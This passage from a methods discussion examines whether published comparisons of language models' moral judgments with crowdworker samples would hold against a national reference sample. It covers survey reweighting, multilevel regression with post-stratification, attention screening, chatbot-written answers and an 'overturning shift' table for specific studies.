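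Without that measurement, a researcher can still estimate which ratings are most at risk. If a trait divides people into two groups:

shift in rating = (change in one group's share) × (that group's mean rating − the other group's mean rating)

The following invented example uses a scale from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Liberals make up 50% of the crowdworkers and 30% of the country.

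| Act | Liberals' mean | Everyone else's mean | Shift in the national mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kicking a dog | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Disobeying a boss | 1.6 | 2.1 | +0.10 |
| Sex between unmarried adults | 0.3 | 1.3 | +0.20 |

Ratings of sexuality, religious duty and purity should differ most between crowdworkers and national samples, because religious and political groups disagree about them. Ratings of loyalty and authority should also differ, given the political differences Kirgis cites. Ratings of cruelty and theft should differ less. These are predictions about the order of the shifts, which could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

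Weighting the crowdworkers by ideology would remove the shifts in the table only if conservatives on MTurk resemble conservatives elsewhere. Coppock and colleagues mention a common belief that they differ, but also cite research that challenges it. Suppose 40% of conservatives on MTurk are religious, compared with 60% nationally, and religious conservatives rate unmarried sex 1.5 points more wrong than other conservatives do. After weighting by ideology, the conservatives' mean would still be 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points too lenient. The census weights for the Moral Machine's players had a similar weakness because they left out religion.

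Probability samples depend on a version of the same assumption. Coppock cites response rates of 9% for American telephone surveys, so even a random sample represents the country only if weighting removes the important differences between people who answer and people who don't. A national mean is a better target than a crowdworker mean, but it also has error that the reported margin of error doesn't include.

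### Which moral effects differ between kinds of people

For trolley cases, the known differences between groups in the size of a contrast are small. In an early web-based study, people's judgments followed the principle of double effect, under which harm is easier to justify as a side effect than as a means. This pattern varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity, religion or nationality, but the sample covered only a limited range of people.

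Ideology and age also made little difference to most of the effects that Coppock and colleagues analyzed. They had no measure of religiosity, which may matter more for moral judgments than for opinions on trade or home foreclosures. Their groups were fairly small, so they could have missed modest differences.

The 45-country study tested whether force and intention have a stronger joint effect on people in collectivist cultures, which emphasize a person's ties to the group. Its planned analyses were inconclusive. The researchers found moderate evidence for a stronger joint effect in two unplanned analyses that included all participants. One used a country-level measure of collectivism with the speedboat cases, and the other used an individual measure with the trolley cases. Both Bayes factors were below the study's threshold of 10.

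The evidence was stronger for a difference in the level of ratings. People who scored higher on vertical individualism, which combines independence with an acceptance of competition and inequality, rated the sacrifices as more acceptable. If crowdworkers and the public differ on this trait, their mean ratings could differ even if the effect of force is the same.

Participants in the same survey rated how religious they were from 1 to 10 and reported their age, education and income. The data are public, so researchers could check, without recruiting new participants, whether the effect of personal force varies with religiosity. Because the participants were so young, however, the data would be more useful for studying religiosity than age.

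Contrasts are most likely to change when people disagree along religious or political lines about the feature that varies. One example is the difference in ratings between helping a patient die and withdrawing treatment. Suppose this contrast is 50 points among religious people and 20 points among others, and that the religious share rises from 30% among crowdworkers to 60% in the country. The overall contrast would grow by 0.3 × 30 = 9 points.

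An average over many dilemmas would dilute this change. If only one of the 13 dilemmas that Cheung and colleagues used to measure omission bias behaved like this, the average would move by about 0.7 points. The average on a medical ethics benchmark could move much more.

### Inattention and screening

Careless respondents shrink a contrast, and Pew found more of them in its opt-in samples than in its probability panels. At the rates Pew found, moving from an opt-in sample to a probability panel would make a contrast about 7% larger, increasing 30 points to 32. This would counter the tendency in Coppock and colleagues' slopes toward smaller effects in national samples. They note that many studies find that MTurk workers provide high-quality data, so Pew's opt-in rate may not apply to MTurk when those replications were run.

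Researchers can screen out inattentive people, but strict exclusion rules can remove most of a sample. The 45-country study asked participants to respond to statements such as "I was born on February 30th" and to identify what had happened in the dilemma. It also excluded people who found the material confusing, had technical problems, weren't native speakers of the survey's language or already knew such dilemmas. Together these rules removed 80.6% of the participants.

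Losing that many people makes standard errors about 2.3 times as large. If the discarded answers were as variable as the others, the screening would make an effect easier to detect only if more than 56% of the original sample had shown no effect. The effects of force and intention were just as clear when the researchers included everyone, and evidence for the interaction in the Eastern cluster's trolley cases became strong only when they did. But including inattentive answers shrinks the estimated size of an effect, however large the sample is.

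Screening also changes who is in the sample, so a national sample that loses many people to it may no longer represent the nation. The researchers worried that their rules had removed both educated people, who were more likely to know the trolley problem from college, and people with poor reading comprehension. They reported results with and without exclusions, which shows whether the screening affects the conclusion.

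### Familiarity, timing and answers written by models

Crowdworkers may have seen trolley cases many times before. Coppock describes MTurk workers who complete dozens of academic surveys in a week, and he cites a paper by Stewart and colleagues that says the average laboratory samples from a population of 7,300 workers. Another paper he cites reports that using experienced participants can reduce effect sizes.

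The 45-country researchers expected the same, but the interaction between force and intention stayed the same size or grew when they included people who knew such dilemmas. In the Southern cluster's trolley cases, the share of variance it explained after accounting for the other effects rose from 1.4% to 2.6%. Familiarity may change how people judge a case, or it may be more common among people who would show a larger effect anyway, such as the college-educated. A national sample would probably contain fewer people who know the trolley problem, but these results give no clear reason to expect larger contrasts in such a sample.

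Results can also change when researchers repeat an experiment later. Peyton (2020) reports that experiments from before the COVID-19 pandemic replicated during it, with smaller effects in the same direction. Changes in who took part mattered, but adding pandemic-related content made little difference. A model's effect could therefore look amplified next to a recent human sample but not next to an older one, even if both samples came from the same kind of source.

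Answers written by language models create a different error because they pull the human contrast toward the contrast of the model that wrote them:

recorded contrast = (1 − share written by models) × (human contrast) + (share written by models) × (model's contrast)

Suppose the human contrast is 30 points and the model's is 90. If a model writes 20% of the supposedly human answers, the recorded human contrast is 42 points, and the model's contrast appears to exceed it by 48 points instead of 60. At 46%, the highest estimate for MTurk workers in the study that Mint cites, the recorded contrast would be about 58 points and the excess about 32. That percentage may not apply to moral ratings, since clicking a number takes less effort than asking a chatbot. Attention checks may not catch these answers, because a capable model can pass them.

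Members of probability panels can use chatbots too, so a national sample would not necessarily solve the problem. The reassuring comparisons between MTurk and national samples provide no evidence about chatbot use, because Coppock ran his replications in 2015, years before workers could ask ChatGPT for an answer.

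## Which conclusions would survive a national reference sample

Nobody has measured how far crowdworkers' moral judgments differ from those of a whole country. But for most conclusions we can calculate the **overturning shift**, the smallest change in the human answers that would make the conclusion false.

| Claim | Overturning shift |
|---|---|
| A model's level is above or below people's | The gap between the model's answer and people's |
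| People's contrast has the same direction as the model's | The size of the human contrast |
| A model's contrast is larger or smaller than people's | The gap between the two contrasts |
| A model agrees with the majority | The distance of the human share from 50% |
| Model A is closer to people than model B on one measure | The distance from the human answer to the midpoint between the two models |

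For the claims about contrasts, the change that counts is d(1) − d(0), the difference between the shifts in the two conditions.

### How large a shift to expect

The two human samples in Wu and Dreher's whistleblowing study come closest to an actual swap of reference samples, because both rated nearly the same story. People rated the four endings on five scales, which gives 20 average ratings per sample. These ratings differed between the 125 volunteers and the 742 members of an online panel by 0.24 points on average and by 0.59 at most. The five contrasts between silence and disclosure differed by 0.28 points on average and by 0.48 at most.

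The contrasts were no more stable than the levels. Between the two samples, the average rating of the whistleblower's character fell by 0.55 points when the story ended with going to a newspaper, but by only 0.06 when it ended with silence, so taking the difference between the endings cancelled little of the shift. Chance could explain much of this, since the smaller sample had only about 30 people per ending. The change in the story's wording may also have contributed.

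The percentages from the two human samples that answered trolley cases differed by 16 and 24 points in their levels and by 8 points in their contrast, though the samples answered different questions. If overturning a conclusion would take a shift of more than about 0.6 rating points or 24 percentage points, none of these differences would be large enough to do it, but a national sample could still differ by more.

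### Verdicts on the main conclusions

None of the evaluations in the next table repeated its human study on a national probability sample, so the table's judgments about which conclusions would survive are inferences. "Direction only" means the direction of the human contrast would probably hold but its size might not. "Quota reference already used" describes the existing sample and doesn't mean the conclusion has been confirmed in a national probability sample.

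| Conclusion | Kind of claim | Human reference | Overturning shift | Verdict (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models prefer the switch to the push, as people do (Pfeffer and colleagues; Himmelreich) | Direction of contrast | Moral Machine visitors | 30 percentage points | Likely to survive |
| Harm is less permissible as a means than as a side effect (Fränken and colleagues) | Direction of contrast | 100 Prolific users | 0.09 rating points | Uncertain |
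| Avoidable harm is less permissible (Fränken and colleagues) | Direction of contrast | 100 Prolific users | 0.24 rating points | Direction only |
| Models favor impersonal sacrifices, as people do (*A moral Turing test*) | Direction of contrast | 30 Prolific users | 0.69 standard deviations | Direction only |
| Disclosure improves judgments of a whistleblower's character (Wu and Dreher) | Direction of contrast | 125 volunteers | 1.23 rating points | Likely to survive |
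| DeepSeek-V3 shows a smaller character effect than people (Wu and Dreher) | Size of contrast | 125 volunteers | 0.11 rating points | Uncertain |
| Models amplify omission bias (Cheung and colleagues) | Size of contrast | 285 Americans, probably a quota sample | About 49 percentage points in dilemmas about helping | Quota reference already used |
| Models have a stronger "no" bias than people (Cheung and colleagues) | Size of contrast | 491 people in the third study | 5 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model | Uncertain for the least affected model |
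| Models spare humans over pets, as people do (Takemoto) | Direction of contrast | Moral Machine players | About 30 points in the share spared | Likely to survive |
| GPT-4o and o1 models reverse people's preference for the fit (*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*) | Direction of contrast | Moral Machine players | About 10 points in the share spared | Direction only |
| Models react too weakly to changes of meaning (*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*) | Size of contrast | 374 Prolific users | 0.95 to 1.78 rating points | Likely to survive |
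| Most models accept less instrumental harm than people (Marraffini and colleagues) | Level | 282 people | More than 1 rating point for six models | Likely to survive |
| Models can predict clear-cut moral judgments (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Majority label | MTurk workers | 30 percentage points at 80% agreement | Likely to survive |
| Models oppose the COVID-19 hospital transfer, as most people do (Barabadi and colleagues) | Majority label | Iranian bilinguals | 3 percentage points | Uncertain |
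| Claude Sonnet 4.5 agrees with people more than ChatGPT 5.2 (Machidon and colleagues) | Ranking | Three raters per item | Two labels in 500 | Uncertain |
| GPT-4 agrees with people more than ChatGPT (Nie and colleagues) | Ranking | 25 Prolific users per story | About one story in 62 | Uncertain |
| GPT-5 ranks acts much as people do (Dillion and colleagues, 2026) | Correlation | 727 Americans, a quota sample | No single figure | Quota reference already used |

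A small shift would overturn the preference for sparing fit people, but its direction would probably hold in a national sample, because whenever Awad and colleagues split the players into two groups by a trait, both groups favored the fit.

### A small contrast and a large one

The difference between means and side effects in OffTheRails is the most fragile contrast in the table. A change of 0.09 points would erase it, and the whistleblowing contrasts changed by three times that much on average.

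Still, the contrast is more likely to get lost in noise than to reverse. If moral effects are proportionally weaker in a national sample, as most of Coppock and colleagues' slopes suggest for political messages, the contrast shrinks but keeps its direction. It would reverse only if the national sample had many more people whose contrast runs the other way. Suppose the two samples differ by half a standard deviation on a trait that correlates at 0.3 with the contrast. For the contrast to reverse, its standard deviation between people would have to be 0.6 points, almost seven times its average size.

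Random error is a bigger problem. The published interval, from −0.16 to −0.03, implies a standard error of about 0.03. Even if the national contrast were −0.09, the interval from an equally precise study would exclude zero only about 77% of the time. If the national contrast were a quarter smaller, the interval would exclude zero about half the time. One national study that found no clear effect would therefore be weak evidence that crowdworkers differ from everyone else.

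The effect of disclosure on character could shrink much more without changing direction. It was 1.23 points in the first sample and 0.96 in the second, a drop of about a fifth. But this effect is an average across three ways of reporting the fraud. Going to a newspaper raised the character rating by 0.68 points over silence in the first sample but by only 0.19 in the second. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for that 0.19 would run from about −0.02 to 0.40.

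This changes the assessment of Llama-3.1-8B. Wu and Dreher single it out for showing no difference between silence and the newspaper, because its contrast was −0.01 and people's was 0.68. Against the second sample, the same contrast would be only 0.20 points too low. On the second version of the story, Llama's contrast was 0.52, larger than people's.

DeepSeek-V3's character contrast was 1.12 points, slightly smaller than the first human sample's and slightly larger than the second's, so whether the model understates or exaggerates the effect depends on the comparison sample. GPT-4o's contrast was 2.27 points, at least a point larger than either human sample's.

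### Levels that hold and levels that don't

Some conclusions about absolute levels would survive a national reference sample because their margins are so wide that no likely shift in the sample would change them. For example, to match GPT-4 on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a national sample would have to be 1.27 points less accepting of instrumental harm than the 282 people, while the two available human groups differ by only 0.07.

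An even safer claim is that GPT-4o approves of pushing the man less than people do. In Pfeffer and colleagues' study the model never said yes, so a different human sample could match its 0% approval rate but not fall below it. A different prompt could still overturn the claim.

The same study shows how easily a level claim can fail when the margin is small. OpenAI's o1-mini answered yes to the push 40.1% of the time, less often than the Moral Machine's visitors (51%) but more often than the younger and older adults in another study (26.9%). An 11-point drop in the visitors' figure would overturn the conclusion that o1-mini endorses the push less often than people do, and the two human samples differ by 24 points.

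Rankings of models by their closeness to human averages can be just as fragile. On impartial beneficence, GPT-4 was closer to the 282 people and Llama 3 70B was closer to the Latin American respondents. The ranking reverses when the human average crosses the midpoint between the two models, which is about 3.83. That midpoint is only 0.18 points from the 282 people's average, and the two human groups differ by 0.23.

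Some majority labels are also easier to overturn than others within the same study. Among Barabadi and colleagues' Persian readers, overturning the label would take a 36-point shift in the lost wallet case but just over 3 points in the COVID-19 transfer case.

### Rankings that are already within sampling error

Machidon and colleagues' first and third models scored 88.9% and 88.3%, a difference of about three items in 500. Flipping the label on an item where the two models disagree takes a point from one and gives it to the other, so two such flips could reverse their ranking.

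This ranking would be doubtful even if the human labels were perfect. If the two models disagreed on only 20 of the 500 items, the standard error on the difference between their scores would still be about 0.9 percentage points, larger than the 0.6-point gap. That error comes from the choice of items, so a longer test would reduce it, but a national sample of raters would not.

The gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT in MoCa is weaker still. Their agreement scores differ by only 1.6 points, and Nie and colleagues report a margin of ±8.9 points on each. Researchers should check whether such a ranking holds on another set of stories before asking whether it would hold with a different sample of respondents.

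### Studies that already use a broader sample

Some studies partly provide a national reference. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had what they call a representative sample of 299 American adults rate the quality of moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. Because the participants judge the answers, a sample that is generous to every text would raise the ratings of both the human and GPT-4 evaluations and leave the difference unchanged. But a sample that particularly liked GPT-4's writing style would change the difference.

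If Cheung and colleagues used Prolific's standard quotas, their finding about omission bias already holds in a sample matched to the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. It could still change in a national reference sample that differs from theirs in traits such as religion and education.

### Reweighting the people already surveyed

Without surveying anyone new, researchers can partly test whether a conclusion would survive a national reference sample. The simplest method is to reweight the respondents to census margins, which are the population shares for each trait taken separately. Suppose 70% of the crowdworkers have a degree, compared with 35% of the country. Each graduate then gets a weight of 0.35 ÷ 0.70 = 0.5, and everyone else gets 0.65 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 2.17.

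The next table applies these weights to invented approval rates.

| | Switch | Footbridge | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 82% | 38% | 44 points |
| Everyone else | 74% | 28% | 46 points |
| Crowdworkers, unweighted | 79.6% | 35.0% | 44.6 points |
| Crowdworkers, reweighted | 76.8% | 31.5% | 45.3 points |

The levels fall by about 3 points and the contrast grows by less than 1 point. A model that approved of the push 33% of the time would go from looking stricter than people to looking more permissive. The estimates also become less precise, because with unequal weights the 300 answers carry only about as much information as 189 equally weighted ones.

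With several traits, the researcher can adjust the weights repeatedly until the share for each trait matches the census. But combinations of traits may still not match. The weighted sample could have the right share of older people and the right share of people without degrees while having almost no older people without degrees.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification deals with the combinations directly:

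1. Fit a regression that predicts each person's answer from the version of the case and the person's traits. "Multilevel" means that the estimates for small groups borrow information from the rest of the sample.
2. Use the regression to predict the average answer, θ, in every cell, such as women aged 30 to 44 with a degree.
3. Average the predictions, weighting each cell by the number of people it has in the population, N.

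national estimate = (N₁θ₁ + N₂θ₂ + … + N_Jθ_J) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_J)

*Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) recommends the method for online samples partly because these samples often have cells with very few people. This is a common problem in moral psychology. Prolific's quotas for age, sex and ethnicity make 50 cells, and adding four levels of education would make 200. A sample of 300 would then average 1.5 people per cell.

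To estimate a contrast, the researcher makes a national estimate for each version of the case and subtracts one from the other. The regression must let the effect of the version differ between groups. An ordinary linear regression that only lets groups differ in overall strictness will give every group the same contrast. Reweighting the groups then cannot change the contrast, because the researcher has assumed it is the same in all of them.

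Even a correctly built regression can make a contrast look more stable than it is. It pulls the estimates for small groups toward the overall pattern, which hides some of the real differences between those groups. Researchers should therefore report an interval for the change in the contrast as well as the new estimate.

A modest sample can still rule out large changes in a contrast. Suppose 300 people answer each case, 80% approve in one and 35% in the other, and half the respondents to each case are religious. The standard error on the difference between religious and secular people's contrasts is about 7 points, so the study would usually miss a true difference of 10. But if the sample's religious share differs from the nation's by 30 points, the correction to the overall contrast has a standard error of only about 2 points. That is precise enough to show that the correction won't erase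 a 45-point contrast, but not to support a claim that a model's contrast exceeds people's by 3 points.

### Which data sets allow the test

The test needs each person's answers, their traits, and population figures for the same traits in the same categories. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data with potential applications to health disparities* (2023) notes that researchers must estimate the size of each population cell, or combination of traits, if they don't know it. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* cites Prosser and Mellon's finding that the choice of traits matters more than the choice of regression, and warns that a limited census can make good variables hard to find. The US census doesn't ask about religion or politics, two of the traits most likely to affect moral judgments, so an American researcher would need figures on them from a large probability survey.

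Few of the human data sets behind these evaluations meet these conditions.

| Human data | Individual answers | Traits recorded | Can researchers reweight it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine players who took the survey | Yes | Age, sex, income, education, politics, religion | Yes, and Awad and colleagues did so for Americans on four traits |
| The 45-country trolley survey | Yes, public | Age, education, income, religiosity and others | Yes, but it has few older people |
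| MoCa (Nie and colleagues) | Yes, public | None | No |
| The whistleblowing samples (Wu and Dreher) | Yes, public | Only averages for each sample | No |

Fränken and colleagues have also published their data, but with 100 people, reweighting would leave a wide interval around the contrast of 0.09 points, whichever participant traits the data included.

For MoCa, Nie and colleagues collected no personal information except the yes-or-no answers. This was a reasonable way to protect participants, but it makes it impossible to check whether older or more religious people answered differently. Recording age in broad bands and religion in a few categories would have kept most of the protection.

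### What weighting cannot fix

Weighting still depends on the people in each demographic group who joined the study being similar to those who didn't. Crowdworkers weighted to match the country on age, sex and education can still be less religious or more used to surveys.

Researchers can calculate how strongly an unmeasured trait would have to affect a contrast to erase it. If the share of people with the trait differs by 30 percentage points between the weighted sample and the country, the contrasts for people with and without it would have to differ by 1.23 ÷ 0.3 = 4.1 points to erase the effect of disclosure on character, which would be a very large difference on a six-point scale. With the same gap in shares, a difference of 0.3 points would be enough to erase the means contrast in OffTheRails.

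Measured traits can also be hard to balance when two groups barely overlap. Wu and Dreher weighted their two sets of simulated respondents to match on age, gender and student status, but a gap in average age of about 0.3 standard deviations remained, down from about 1.2. They had trimmed the most extreme weights, which stops a few respondents from dominating the result but also limits how closely the groups can match.

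### What an evaluation should report

Readers could make most of these judgments themselves if papers gave a little more detail about their participants. Instead of "a representative sample", a paper should say "285 people from Prolific, with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity", if that is accurate. It should also say when the answers were collected, because newer ones may include text or ratings from chatbots.

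For each headline claim, the paper should give the human answer in each condition, the number of people behind it, an interval, and the size of the shift in human answers that would overturn the claim. A correlation or distance alone isn't enough, because readers can't recover the contrasts and levels from either. A useful sentence for the whistleblowing study would be, "Disclosure raised character ratings by 1.23 points (95% interval 0.86 to 1.60) among 125 volunteers, so the effect would disappear only if the contrast fell by 1.23 points in another sample."

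Benchmarks built on majority labels should publish the votes for each item and a second score that excludes items where the majority was below 60%. If excluding those items reverses the ranking of two models, the original ranking depends on the items whose majority label is most likely to change with a different sample.

The model's answers need the same scrutiny, because a change in either the model's answers or people's can close the gap between them. Oh and Demberg showed that relabeling the options can reverse a model's apparent preferences. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that surface edits to a dilemma had little effect on verdicts, but that changing the point of view, or whether the verdict came before the explanation, changed whom the models blamed. The instability was concentrated in cases that were already borderline for the models. An evaluation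 should therefore report the range of a model's answers across several prompts next to the overturning shift. If changing the prompt moves the model's answers by 10 points and the gap between the model and people is 5 points, the claim is in doubt even without a national sample.
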